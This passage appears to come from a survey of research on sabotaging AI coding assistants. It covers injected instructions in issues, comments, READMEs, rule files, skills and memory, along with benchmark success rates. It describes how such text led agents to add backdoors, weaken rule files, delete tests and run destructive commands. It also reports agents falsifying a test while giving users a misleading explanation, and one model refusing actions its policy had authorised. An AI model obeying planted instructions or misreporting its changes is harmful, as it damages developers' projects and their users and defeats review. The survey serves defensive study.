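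Human review has the least evidence behind it, although most of these remedies depend on it. An experienced developer and a security specialist read all the false reports in the study by Przymus and colleagues. They found the reports plausible at first glance but thought a person who investigated further could have stopped most of them. A busy maintainer, however, has less reason to suspect an attack and less time to look. Changes that seem careful can also mislead a reviewer. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch that added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the original call that ran a system command.

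Reviewers can sometimes catch a bad change without recognising the weakness, by asking whether the reported bug required each part of the change. The reviewing models in the study by Trad and colleagues often failed to make this comparison. Fixing a wrong date in February doesn't require editing the function that reads holiday files, so a reviewer could reject that edit without knowing about path traversal. This approach is much less useful when the weakness is in the lines that the repair had to change, or when the bug report is false and removing the check is the requested fix.

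## Sabotage through issues, comments and documentation

In most experiments on malicious bug reports, the attacker's text is in the issue that the agent has to fix. A stranger could also put it in a comment, a pull request, the project's documentation or a line of source code. The location determines who can plant the text, and it may affect how readily the assistant obeys it. Researchers know much more about who can write in each location than about how the location affects obedience, especially for sabotage, because the benchmarks that compare locations mostly test other attack goals.

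### Who writes the text and why the assistant trusts it

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on most public projects. The assistant usually reads the issue at the start of a task, because the developer has asked it to fix the bug described there. It can't ignore what the stranger wants, because the developer wants it to fulfil requests like "29 February should stay 29 February". The difficulty is telling such a request apart from one the developer would never have agreed to, such as removing the check on holiday files.

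Almost anyone can also comment on the issue. The assistant has good reason to read the comments, since another user may have found the cause or a maintainer may have explained the fix. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents rely on information about where a text came from when they decide what to trust in a GitHub issue. However, a specially written comment could mislead Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI about its origin, and each of them then ran the attacker's command on the developer's machine.

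Some agents read issues without a developer asking them to. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* describes agents that label new issues or look for duplicates, and typically start as soon as somebody opens an issue. An attacker can therefore choose when the agent runs as well as what it reads. Other agents wait for a maintainer to start them. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrates an issue that gets GitHub Copilot to add a backdoor to a project if a maintainer assigns Copilot the issue. This is sabotage under the working definition, though a single demonstration can't show how often such an attack would work.

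A pull request gives an outsider more ways to influence an agent. Its author writes a description and proposes changes, and an agent that reviews the request has to read both. The description should explain why the changes are necessary, so the agent can hardly review them without considering it. The changes can include new documentation, code comments and settings, so an outsider can show the agent the kinds of text that normally only maintainers control, even if nobody accepts the pull request. If somebody does accept it, the damage can spread beyond the project, since Isbarov and colleagues point out that a compromised open-source project endangers everyone who uses its packages.

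*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* explains that maintainers usually write a project's README, its introductory document, and visitors' agents read it, for instance when a developer asks an assistant to add a library to another program. Much of that task is following the README's instructions for installing and using the library. The attacker would have to be a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users, as with jqwik, or a contributor whose change a maintainer had accepted. This may partly explain why the same study found only four attacks in READMEs.

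Comments in source code come from whoever wrote the code, including former contributors and developers of outside packages. The assistant reads these comments when it opens a file to make a change. They often contain instructions it should follow, such as a reminder to update the list of countries whenever somebody adds a new holiday file. The small models that Munir and colleagues tested usually carried out insecure instructions in comments.

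In all these places, the assistant may read more than the developer does. GitHub omits some parts of an issue or README when it formats the text for display, whereas most agents receive the original text. A maintainer who checks an issue on the website before assigning it to an assistant may therefore miss a malicious instruction in the omitted text.

### Comparing places with few samples

Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests for AI systems, includes *CodeIPI*, which compares four places where instructions can be injected. It has 45 samples, each with a bug to fix. Ten are clean, and 35 contain an injected instruction, with ten each in issue text, code comments and READMEs, and five in configuration files.

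CodeIPI has no sabotage category. Of its 35 samples, 15 contain injected text meant to cause exfiltration, ten to run a command and ten to establish persistence. Its results can show whether the assistant follows a stranger's injected instructions, but not whether it would delete files or write faulty code.

The check for persistence comes closest to a check for sabotage. The test program hashes every file in the workspace before and after the agent runs, then looks for new or modified infrastructure files, such as the project's package list, the scripts that Git runs automatically, or the terminal's start-up file. It ignores changes to ordinary source files.

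Applied to the date library, this check would detect an unwanted package on the project's list, which could be sabotage. It would miss a leap-year rule that fails in 2100. It would also miss a deleted test folder, because it looks only for new and modified files. But the first set of hashes already has the information needed to detect the missing tests, so adding deletion as a goal would take little extra work.

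The main result is the resistance rate, the share of injected samples in which the agent did not comply:

| Place of the text | Samples | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comments | 10 | 40% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Issue text | 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| README | 10 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Configuration file | 5 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

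These results date from April 2026, and newer models have since replaced all four. The agents' prompt also warned them about injections, so an agent without that warning might have done worse.

The table's 80% resistance rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on issue text seems to be wrong. The model explicitly identified one of the injections there and ignored it. Inspect Evals counts detected injections as resisted, but the 80% appears to leave this sample out. Counting it gives 90%, which is consistent with the model's published overall rate of 88.6% (31 of 35).

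For Claude Sonnet 4, READMEs were much safer than code comments, and the difference is probably more than chance. The results were safe 10 out of 10 times for READMEs and 4 out of 10 for code comments. The 95% Wilson intervals, which show the underlying rates that would fit each result, are about 72% to 100% and 17% to 69%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9 out of 10 in both places, with an interval of about 60% to 98%. The two models' intervals for code comments overlap slightly, so even the rise from 40% to 90% is less certain than it looks.

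In the Inspect Evals results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 together complied with 1 of 20 injections in code comments, 2 of 20 in issue text and 1 of 20 in READMEs. These results hardly support its conclusion that code comments and issue text remain the most effective places for an attack, even on the newer models. Most of the evidence for a difference between locations comes from the oldest Claude model in the table.

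Inspect Evals' explanation is still plausible. An agent has to read the issue and the surrounding code carefully to fix a bug, which may make instructions there harder to resist. However, an agent may fix a small bug without opening the README. That run would count as a success in the resistance rate, even though the agent never saw the instructions.

The mix of goals must also differ at least slightly between places, because CodeIPI's 15, 10 and 10 samples can't be divided in the same proportions among goal groups of ten and five. If code comments contained more of the goals that Claude Sonnet 4 accepted, they would look riskier than they are.

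The published resistance rates may be too high. Five days after releasing them, the maintainers corrected the exfiltration check so that it also searches the output of the agent's tools for planted secrets, which the earlier version may have missed. A model can also resist injections because it is less capable. GPT-4o-mini resisted 85.7% of the injections, as many as GPT-4o, but fixed only 44.4% of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed every bug while complying with 11 of the 35 injections, so its users would have had no failed repair to make them suspicious.

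### What malicious issues do to the project

*IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) is a much larger experiment that tests goals that can damage a project. The researchers gave malicious issues to Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. They turned six ordinary issues from two Python projects, SymPy (a mathematics library) and requests (a library for contacting websites), into 696 malicious variants. They tested every variant on six combinations of harness and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. A run counts as a successful attack if the assistant carries out the unsafe action.

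The attack succeeded in 2,776 runs, or 66.5%. The higher figure of 79% in the title of a blog post, Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), is the rate for Codex Desktop alone. The post also gives the rates for the four goals:

| What the issue asks for | Success rate | Possible damage to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Install the attacker's package | 96.6% | The project may come to depend on unsafe code |
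| Weaken the assistant's rule files | 84.7% | The project loses a safeguard |
| Add a script that runs repeatedly | 59.8% | A script attached to Git can interfere with later work |
| Start an excessive number of processes | 24.9% | Work slows down or stops, but the files stay intact |

Rule files tell assistants what they may do in a project, and they are often stored next to the source code. Changing them is the clearest case of damage to the project's own files. A malicious issue can weaken a project this way without changing the program, and the altered rules remain after the developer closes the issue.

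The other goals are harder to classify. Installing a package on the developer's computer gives the attacker a chance to run code there, but it doesn't change the project unless the package is also added to the project's list of dependencies. Scripts that run repeatedly can be in the terminal's start-up file, which is outside the project, or in the folder that holds the project's version history. Starting thousands of processes obstructs work, but a restart may stop them. The 66.5% figure is therefore not a sabotage rate. None of the goals was to delete files, change what the program calculates or rewrite a test.

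The attacks succeeded nearly four times as often when the goal was to install a package as when it was to start 10,000 processes. Only the first is a normal step in fixing a bug, which fits the idea that models judge a request partly by whether it resembles ordinary programming work. If so, a request to edit a test might be closer to the top of the table, but nobody can infer a rate for it from these four goals.

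The model made a large difference. Daniel Vaughan reports success rates of 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 41.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. He also gives 41.1% for the Claude Code harness, but this figure apparently leaves out the runs in which Claude Code used GPT-5.4. Each of the three harnesses accounts for a third of all runs, so their rates should average to the overall rate of 66.5%, but the published rates average 62.3%. The totals imply that attacks on GPT-5.4 in Claude Code succeeded about two-thirds of the time.

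All of the refusals came from the model rather than the software around it. Of the 1,400 runs in which the assistant blocked the attack, the model refused the action itself in 82.9% and objected to the source of the instruction in the other 17.1%. Distrust of the source therefore stopped only about 6% of all attacks, although every attack came from an untrustworthy source.

The harness must have had some influence, however. Codex Desktop and Cursor ran the same two models, but attacks succeeded in 79.2% of runs on one and 66.5% on the other. Perhaps the harnesses' instructions made the models more or less cautious, in which case refusals caused by the harness would be counted as the model's.

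The 4,176 runs also contain less information than their number suggests. Changing an attack's position in the issue, its language from English to French, its capitalisation or the font size in an attached PDF did not affect the outcome, so many of the 696 variants behaved like repetitions of a few attacks. Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, an entry in a catalogue of research on such attacks, also notes that all runs used the same wording for the developer's request. The results are good evidence about these six issues, but they support much weaker conclusions about issues in general.

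### Sabotage with a cover story

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that included attacks on tests and files. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents running 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding agents working in copies of open-source projects or reviewing pull requests. The organisers built these from records of real coding sessions.

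Each scenario fixes the user's task, the harmful action and the one place where a participant can insert text. The agent receives a conversation that already contains this text, so it can't avoid the attack by failing to open a file. The participant sees the conversation beforehand and knows which action would count as a successful attack. Few real attackers would have this advantage, and the organisers describe their results as an upper limit on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn.

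In one scenario, a user asks the agent to contribute to a package for connecting to databases. The project's documentation contains an attack disguised as an ordinary task for contributors, which is meant to make a particular test pass regardless of what the program does. In a recorded success, the agent edited the test and told the user that the change would make testing more stable. The edit falsified the check, so the developer lost a warning.

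In another scenario, a comment in a Makefile, a file of commands for building the program, recommends a clean-up command that would destroy files. The attacker wants the agent to run the command and then present it to the user as recommended maintenance. The organisers also give inserting a backdoor during a bug fix as an example of the kind of harm they had in mind.

Most scenarios have two success checks. A program checks whether the agent ran the specified command or modified the expected file, and a language model scores the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. One criterion is always that the answer doesn't reveal the attack, and the Makefile scenario also requires the false explanation. When both checks apply, an attack must pass both to succeed. Seven of the 41 scenarios use only the program, and two use only the model.

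Attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.51% of attempts, compared with 4.82% for agents that use tools such as email and 3.13% for agents that operate a screen. The 2.51% covers all the coding scenarios, and the organisers publish no separate rate for sabotage. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios in the main results, including any that involved sabotage. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, failed in 13 of the 37.

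The low percentage is compatible with the 66.5% in *IssueTrojanBench* because the two studies measured success differently. Participants could try as many versions of an attack as they liked, and every distinct attempt counts in the denominator, including first drafts. They also had to hide the result. In contrast, *IssueTrojanBench* used fixed attacks and counted the unsafe action whether or not the assistant mentioned it.

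Agents often failed to hide the result of a harmful action. Across all agent types, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but passed both checks in only 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its answer also passed only about a quarter of the time. The published success rates therefore understate how often agents did something harmful.

An honest answer from the agent is often more useful after sabotage than after theft, because a developer who reads that the agent changed a test can restore the old version before releasing anything. If the agent instead reports that it improved the test's stability, the developer may never look. The Arena's double criterion is therefore a good measure of the sabotage that is most likely to last, but measuring how often files get damaged requires the results of the first check alone. An honest report could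 come too late to help with the destructive command in the Makefile.

### The same goal in different places

The Arena can't show whether where the attacker's text appears affects how often the assistant obeys it, because each scenario uses a different location and a different goal. If attacks through the Makefile succeeded more often than attacks through the documentation, the reason could be the file, the task or the difference between running a command and editing a test.

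*IssueTrojanBench* puts each kind of attack in six places. The success rate was 72.2% in each of five: the body of the issue, a comment on it, a PDF attachment, an outside website and a comment in the source code. It was 16.7% in the alternative text of an image, a written description that most readers never see. According to Daniel Vaughan, the software in many configurations cuts or removes this text before the model receives it. If that happened in these tests, it would explain the lower rate without the assistant trusting alternative text any less.

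Five independent results are unlikely to agree to a tenth of a percentage point by chance. Each assistant probably responded to a given attack the same way wherever the attack appeared, or the percentages come from a small number of distinct cases. The percentages would fit 13 and 3 out of 18, for example. Either way, moving the same text from an issue to a comment or an attachment made no visible difference.

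Ye and colleagues' theory of role confusion would predict this, because an instruction sounds the same in an issue as in a PDF. But the results in *CARI* fit the theory less well, since the same text succeeded far more often in a server's error message than in a debugging document.

The text's connection to the task may explain why the two results differ. An issue, its comments and the documents it refers to seem to be part of the job the developer assigned, as does an error message that appears when the assistant tests its repair, whereas a general debugging guide is only background. The poor results for README attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 would also fit this pattern. If so, distrusting the issue while letting the assistant follow documents linked from it would give a developer very little protection.

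*RepoGuardBench* tests small, publicly available models on combinations of five kinds of text (READMEs, issues, code comments, test logs and rule files) and five harmless stand-ins for attack goals. Code comments and rule files carried the highest risk. This agrees with CodeIPI's results for Claude Sonnet 4 on code comments but not with the equal rates in *IssueTrojanBench*. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, never attempted the unsafe action, while the largest, with 14 billion, did so in 83% of comparable runs. The smallest may have been too limited to follow the instruction, so a ranking of places from these models may not hold for a commercial assistant.

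A strict sandbox stopped nearly all the attacks in *RepoGuardBench*, and most of the few that succeeded deleted tests. The instructions to delete them came mainly from rule files, so the result is little evidence of whether a stranger's comment could do the same.

Testing every goal in every place doesn't guarantee a useful comparison. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) combined 85 goals with four ways of attacking an agent, but 99.41% of the attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded, so the results can't show whether one way is more dangerous than another.

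No one has yet compared injection locations using sabotage goals such as deleting tests or writing a faulty leap-year rule. A fair experiment would keep the bug and the injected sentence the same and change only where the sentence appears. It would need far more than CodeIPI's ten samples per location. If the true success rates were 40% in one location and 60% in another, it would take about 97 independent runs in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The experimenter should also record whether the assistant opened the text containing the sentence, because a README it never read may become dangerous when a developer asks for help with installation.

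## Sabotage through rule files, skills and memory

Rule files, skill files and stored memories exist to guide the assistant. A developer who adds a rule to run the tests before every commit expects the assistant to obey it, whereas the assistant should treat an issue about leap years as a description of a bug. If an attacker gets a harmful instruction into a rule file, skill file or memory, the assistant has a good reason to follow it and may keep doing so in later tasks.

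### When the assistant reads each one

Rule files, which include the "memory files" that Santos de Moura and colleagues studied, contain instructions such as how to name files and which libraries to use. The harness usually adds them to the prompt when the assistant starts work on a project. Developers write some rule files themselves and copy others from the internet. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the rule files for *Your AI, My Shell* from a public Cursor collection that more than 33,000 GitHub users had starred.

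A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts and other files. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness first gives the model only the skill's name, location and a short description. The model reads the full instructions when it selects the skill for a task. A malicious spreadsheet skill could therefore do nothing for months, then affect every task that involves a spreadsheet.

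Stored memory consists of notes about the user, such as preferences and current projects. Either the assistant or a separate program writes these notes based on the conversation. Some assistants include every note in every later prompt, while others include only those that seem relevant. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a malicious document causes the assistant to store a false note. The note has no effect until the assistant uses it in a later conversation.

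| Guidance | Usual author | When the model reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule file | The developer, a colleague or a public collection | At the start of work on the project | Until somebody edits or removes the file |
| Skill | Often an outside developer | The description at the start, the rest when the skill seems relevant | Until somebody updates or uninstalls it |
| Stored memory | The assistant or a memory program | In every conversation, or when the note seems relevant | Until somebody corrects or deletes the note |

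Many defences against prompt injection mark outside text as data and train the model to ignore any instructions in it. As Schmotz and colleagues point out, this doesn't work for a skill, because a skill consists of instructions. The model has to work out which instructions are harmful, and it may need a lot of context about the project to do that.

Text from a stranger can also gain authority before it reaches the model. Harnesses put skill descriptions in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority even over the user's instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues, who reconstructed the prompts of several assistants partly from leaked copies, report that stored memories go there too. Assistants also tend to paraphrase what they store, so a line from a malicious document may come back as a statement of the user's preferences, with no sign of its source.

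Sabotage through rule files, skills or memory is harder to recover from. A developer can restore a deleted test folder from the version history, but if the instruction to delete it came from a skill or a memory, the assistant may delete the folder again the next day.

### Destructive commands in rule files

Liu and colleagues tested rule files with a program called AIShellJack. The program adds an attack payload to a rule file, opens a project in a coding editor, asks the assistant to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) and records every command the assistant runs. Its 314 payloads cover 70 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They come from an existing library of commands that companies use to test whether their security software detects attacks.

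The researchers ran the payloads in 2025 on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded on each of five projects. On one of those projects, they also tested two specific models. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 69.1% of the attacks succeeded in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 76.8% succeeded in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot. Newer models have since replaced these two models, so the often-quoted range of 41% to 84% describes the assistants of 2025.

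Twenty of the payloads belong to Impact, the ATT&CK tactic closest to sabotage. They succeeded in 83 of 100 runs in Cursor's Auto mode, the third-highest rate among the 11 tactics.

The 83% success rate comes from 100 runs, which tested the same 20 payloads in each of five projects. Between 15 and 17 payloads worked in each project, so the result is evidence about only 20 commands. An attack counted as a success if the assistant ran a matching command, even if the command did not finish its work. Two of the researchers checked a sample of results by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If the same share holds for Impact, the assistant completed the action in about 74% of runs.

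The payloads were also Linux commands rather than changes to source code. ATT&CK's Impact category covers more than sabotage, and it excludes some deletions. For example, one payload told the assistant to overwrite and delete a temporary file, which ATT&CK classifies as hiding one's tracks. The 83% figure therefore suggests that a 2025 assistant would readily run a damaging command from a rule file, but it doesn't measure how often assistants ruined projects.

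A smaller test in the same study comes closer to that. To see whether denying the assistant access to the terminal would help, Liu and colleagues changed the payloads to have it write the commands into one of the project's program files. In 277 of 314 attempts (88.2%), the resulting file contained malicious code from the payload. They present this as a way around a defence, but it is also sabotage under the working definition, because the project now contains code that will attack whoever runs it. However, the test used only one project, and a developer who looked at the changes would have a fair chance of noticing a system command unrelated to the task.

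The attacks' success depended heavily on wording. In tests with 20 payloads for collecting data, changing the developer's request or moving the attack within the rule file made little difference, but changing the sentences around the attack reduced the number of successes from 17 to 0. Rewording the error messages in *CARI* had a similarly large effect.

All of these tests let the assistant run commands without approval and assume that the malicious text is already in the rule file. An attacker could get it there by publishing a useful set of rules for others to copy, or by filing an issue like those in *IssueTrojanBench* that led assistants to weaken their own rule files.

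### The same deletion in two projects

SKILL-INJECT separates instructions that no assistant should follow from instructions that could be legitimate. It has 30 "obvious" injections, such as deleting the whole file system or encrypting the user's documents for ransom, and 41 "contextual" injections, which are harmful in some settings and harmless in others. The researchers put the injections into 23 skills and combined them with tasks for the assistant, which gave 76 obvious and 126 contextual pairs.

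The contextual case they explain in most detail is a backup. A skill for making presentations tells the assistant to upload a copy of each finished file to a central server. The assistant should do this if the server belongs to the user's employer, but following the same instruction would give away a confidential document if the server belongs to the skill's author.

An instruction to delete files can also be harmless in one situation and destructive in another. Suppose the date library has a skill for preparing a new release, which tells the assistant to empty the holiday folder first. If a script rebuilds all the holiday lists from official calendars, this only clears out old files. But if volunteers have spent the week correcting the lists by hand and haven't committed their work, the same step destroys their corrections, which is sabotage if the skill's author intended it. The skill's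 text is the same in both cases, so the assistant would have to check how the project makes its holiday lists, or ask.

Even some of the obvious injections are harmful only in certain contexts. One of them, in a spreadsheet skill, has the assistant delete every database file in the working folder. This would seriously harm most people, but some projects create temporary databases for their tests and delete them afterwards.

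To see whether assistants use context, Schmotz and colleagues ran the contextual injections with no policy, with a policy that authorised the action, and with one that forbade it. The published results conflict. The main text gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a rate of 41.0% without a policy, for example, while the full table gives 8.6%. These figures are from the full table and show how often the assistant carried out the injected instruction:

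| Model | No policy | Authorised | Forbidden | Authorised minus forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 29.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | −5.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 28.8 points |

An assistant that followed the policies perfectly would score 100 points in the last column, and none of these came close. Claude Opus 4.5 looks safe on the forbidden actions alone, but it also refused nearly all the authorised ones. In one recorded answer, it treated the authorising policy as part of the attack. That reaction is understandable, because the policy is worded as a demand for obedience and approves the same action as a suspicious skill's instructions, and the researchers say they did not try to make it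 look innocuous. But a developer using such an assistant would have to do a lot of clearing up by hand.

The obvious injections succeeded in 8.5% of single runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.9% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Schmotz and colleagues don't give a separate rate for destructive instructions. In their breakdown of 76 injections, 26 steal data and only six delete or corrupt it, so even the 68.3% rate would be possible if every attempt to destroy data had failed.

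When the researchers calculated how many tasks each assistant completed, they also excluded cases in which the assistant deleted files it needed, because it could not then finish the user's task. This makes sense for measuring the assistant's ability, but for a study of sabotage it leaves out the cases in which the user most clearly lost something.

### Skills that run a harmful script

Attacks worked better when the skill came with a script and its instructions only said to run it. In SKILL-INJECT, this raised the success rate from 53.8% to 71.8% for contextual injections and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. The model often ran the script without reading it.

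Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJect*, automated this kind of attack. They took 100 real skills from ClawHub, a public site for sharing them, and added a harmful script to each. A language model then rewrote the skill's instructions, using the results of failed attempts, to get the assistant to run the script. They tested four goals in Claude Code with several companies' models, and they do report one of them, "unauthorized write", separately:

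| Model in Claude Code | Success rate for unauthorised writes |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 98% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% |
| Average | 83.5% |

Their term covers changing, deleting or encrypting important files outside the folder the assistant may work in, so it is narrower than the "unauthorised write" of Zhang and colleagues, which includes harmless copies. It also excludes the project the assistant is working on. The attack could destroy another project on the same computer, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could damage the current project's tests or source code.

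Jia and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the assistant ran the script, whether or not any file changed. They explain that the final damage depends on permissions and other protections. The 83.5% is best read as the share of cases in which the attacker got a chance to damage files.

The attacker's rehearsals account for part of the success. Without feedback from failed attempts, the rate for unauthorised writes on GLM-4.7 was 83% instead of 98%. When the researchers kept the finished skills unchanged and gave the assistant 20 new tasks for each, the rate was 70%. The 70% figure is probably the most relevant to someone who downloads a malicious skill, because the attacker can't know exactly what that person will use it for.

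The attacks succeeded less often against stronger models. In a test on 30 of the skills, the combined success rate for all four goals was 28.7% with GPT-5.4 and 29.2% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 95.8% with DeepSeek-V4-flash.

The high rates for these carefully rewritten skills may not apply to malicious skills in general. Jia and colleagues also tested malicious skills they found online, and most of the harmful instructions had no effect because the assistants refused or ignored them. When they wrote harmful commands directly into the instructions of their own 100 skills, none of the attacks worked. Direct instructions succeeded much more often in SKILL-INJECT, so the result must depend on the instructions and models used.

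As a defence, the researchers told the assistant to read every script before running it and to refuse if it found something harmful, including unauthorised writes. On GLM-4.7, this cut the attack success rate from 98% to 10% for information disclosure, but only from 98% to 77% for unauthorised writes. The result comes from one model and one set of scripts, but it supports the earlier conjecture that assistants find damage harder to recognise than theft because damage looks more like ordinary work.

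Checking skills before installation has had mixed results. When Schmotz and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it would recommend a skill, it approved 97.1% of the clean ones and only 4.4% of those with an injection. Four dedicated scanners detected an average of only 61.5% of the skills from SkillJect. The two tests used different skills, so they can't show whether a general model is the better scanner. But the harder SkillJect skills had their harmful part in a separate file, and a scanner that looks at each file alone could easily miss the connection.

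### A false memory that changes a setting

*Hidden in Memory* has a category called "operational sabotage", which makes it unusual among these studies. It covers ten kinds of error in data, rules or automation that look plausible but cause trouble later. Pulipaka and colleagues applied each to five areas of business, including recruitment, manufacturing and the handling of security incidents, which gave 50 attack goals. None of the areas is software development, but the errors would fit a software project well. The examples in this table are invented:

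| Kind of error | How it could appear in the date library |
|---|---|
| Changed number | The library rejects years after 2099 |
| Inverted status | The build counts a failed test as passed |
| Silent omission | The check on holiday file names disappears |
| Wrong path | The program loads an old holiday list |
| Broken structure | A holiday file has dates in a format that the program misreads |
| Shifted timing | The nightly tests start after the release |
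| Endless work | The program retries a failed download forever |
| Changed meaning | The contributors' guide makes a required review optional |
| False alarms | Harmless warnings appear until everybody ignores them |
| Standing exception | Changes from one account skip the security check |

Nearly all of these make the code wrong or unsafe, or falsify a check. Developers are least likely to notice these kinds of damage, and the benchmarks for rule files and skills hardly test for them.

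One of the goals is to delay an alarm that warns a security team about repeated failed logins. The attacker wants it to go off after 50 failures instead of 5, and wants the records to describe the change as a deliberate decision about risk. The attack starts when the user gives the assistant a document, such as a report or a code file. Text in the document gets the assistant to store a note that the user wants the higher limit. The alarm is still unchanged when the conversation ends.

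Some weeks later, the user asks the assistant to update the alarm settings. The document is no longer in the prompt, but the memory system retrieves the note because it is about the same subject. The assistant sets the limit to 50 and records the false reason, so a colleague who notices the odd number will find an explanation. The alarm still works in a test with 100 failed logins, but an intruder can now try ten times as many passwords before it goes off.

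Pulipaka and colleagues measured the three stages separately for 200 goals that involve actions by an agent. Operational sabotage accounts for a quarter of these goals, and the other goals include theft and taking over systems:

| Model | Stored the false note | Retrieved it for a related task | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
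| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The first column covers assistants that write their own memories. When a separate program wrote them, between 5.5% and 82.5% of the notes were stored. The researchers report that operational sabotage was among the easiest kinds of goal to store and that data theft tended to be harder, so the averages in the first column may be too low for sabotage. A note about an alarm limit, for example, sounds like something a user might want the assistant to remember.

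Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored a false note, but it did nearly as badly as the other models in the later stages. Once a false note was in memory, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. The researchers could measure this only because they put the notes into memory themselves. When a model refused to save a note even on direct request, they used a version that another model had written.

When Pulipaka and colleagues ran the stages together, with real injected notes, the whole attack worked on related tasks between 3.0% and 66.0% of the time, depending on the model. Multiplying the three separate rates gives about 79% for GPT-5.4, which is higher than the measured result for any model. The difference may arise because the notes that get through a real attack are worded less effectively than the ones the researchers planted, or because the goals that are easy to store are harder to carry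 out. On unrelated tasks, the whole attack worked at most 5% of the time. The false note about the alarm would therefore be unlikely to do harm while the user was writing a letter, which also makes early discovery less likely.

A language model judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the false note, and for these tasks it agreed with human judges 97.5% of the time. Its judgments are therefore a reliable measure of whether the attack succeeded. They don't measure how much harm the changed setting would do, and the agents worked in simulated workspaces where nobody depended on the result.

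Better system prompts can stop many false notes. The strongest instructions the researchers tried cut the storage rate for agent goals to zero on GPT-5.4 and 2.5% on Kimi-K2.6. When they adapted the attack to these instructions, the rate rose to 1.0% on GPT-5.4 and 37.5% on Kimi-K2.6. They did not systematically test what happens when users review, correct or delete their memories. This would be well worth knowing for sabotage, because someone who runs a security team has a good chance of spotting a false memory that says they prefer an alarm after 50 failures.

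### How far the tests reach

| Path | Closest test of sabotage | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file | 20 Impact payloads, and malicious commands written into a program file | A matching command ran, or the file contained the code |
| Skill | A few deletions among other attacks, and writes outside the working folder | The assistant carried out the instruction, or ran the script |
| Stored memory | 50 plausible errors in business tasks | The agent's behaviour reflected the false note |

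On software projects, there is more evidence about rule files than about skills or memory, but the results are mixed. Instructions in rule files led small models to delete tests in *RepoGuardBench*, but a malicious rule file made no net difference to code security in the experiment by Santos de Moura and colleagues. It may be easier to get an assistant to run one bad command than to make it write worse code, but the two experiments used different models and instructions, which could also explain the results. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* doesn't settle this because it tested only command execution.

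Most of the evidence on skills is about running commands and stealing data. The main exception is the unauthorised writes in SkillJect, but SkillJect reports a script starting rather than files disappearing. Sabotage was an explicit goal of attacks on memory from the beginning, but nobody has yet tried these ten errors on a coding assistant with a real repository.

Such an experiment would also have to cover more than one task. The researcher could plant the faulty leap-year rule as guidance in each of the three places, give the assistant 20 ordinary jobs on the date library, and count how many leave the code wrong. Halfway through, the researcher would repair the code but leave the guidance in place, as a developer unaware of the attack would, and see whether the error came back.

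## Sabotage compared with theft

In the most direct experiment, planting backdoors and changing security settings succeeded more often than theft, while deletion did no better than theft. The largest search of GitHub for real attacks found about twice as many attempts at theft as at sabotage. It may have undercounted sabotage relative to theft, because it looked only for hidden text and a saboteur has less need to hide a request than a thief does.

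### Four goals under one method

Few experiments allow a fair comparison. CIPR tests only exfiltration, and benchmarks with several goals usually word each attack differently. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a program that uses the same method for four goals. Its payload is code that the assistant runs, not an instruction that it obeys. If the harmful code is in a file that the project's tests load, the assistant triggers it by running the tests. The model only has to overlook the code, without ever agreeing to delete or send anything. The experiment therefore measures how easily each kind of harm goes unnoticed, not how readily a model follows an order to cause it.

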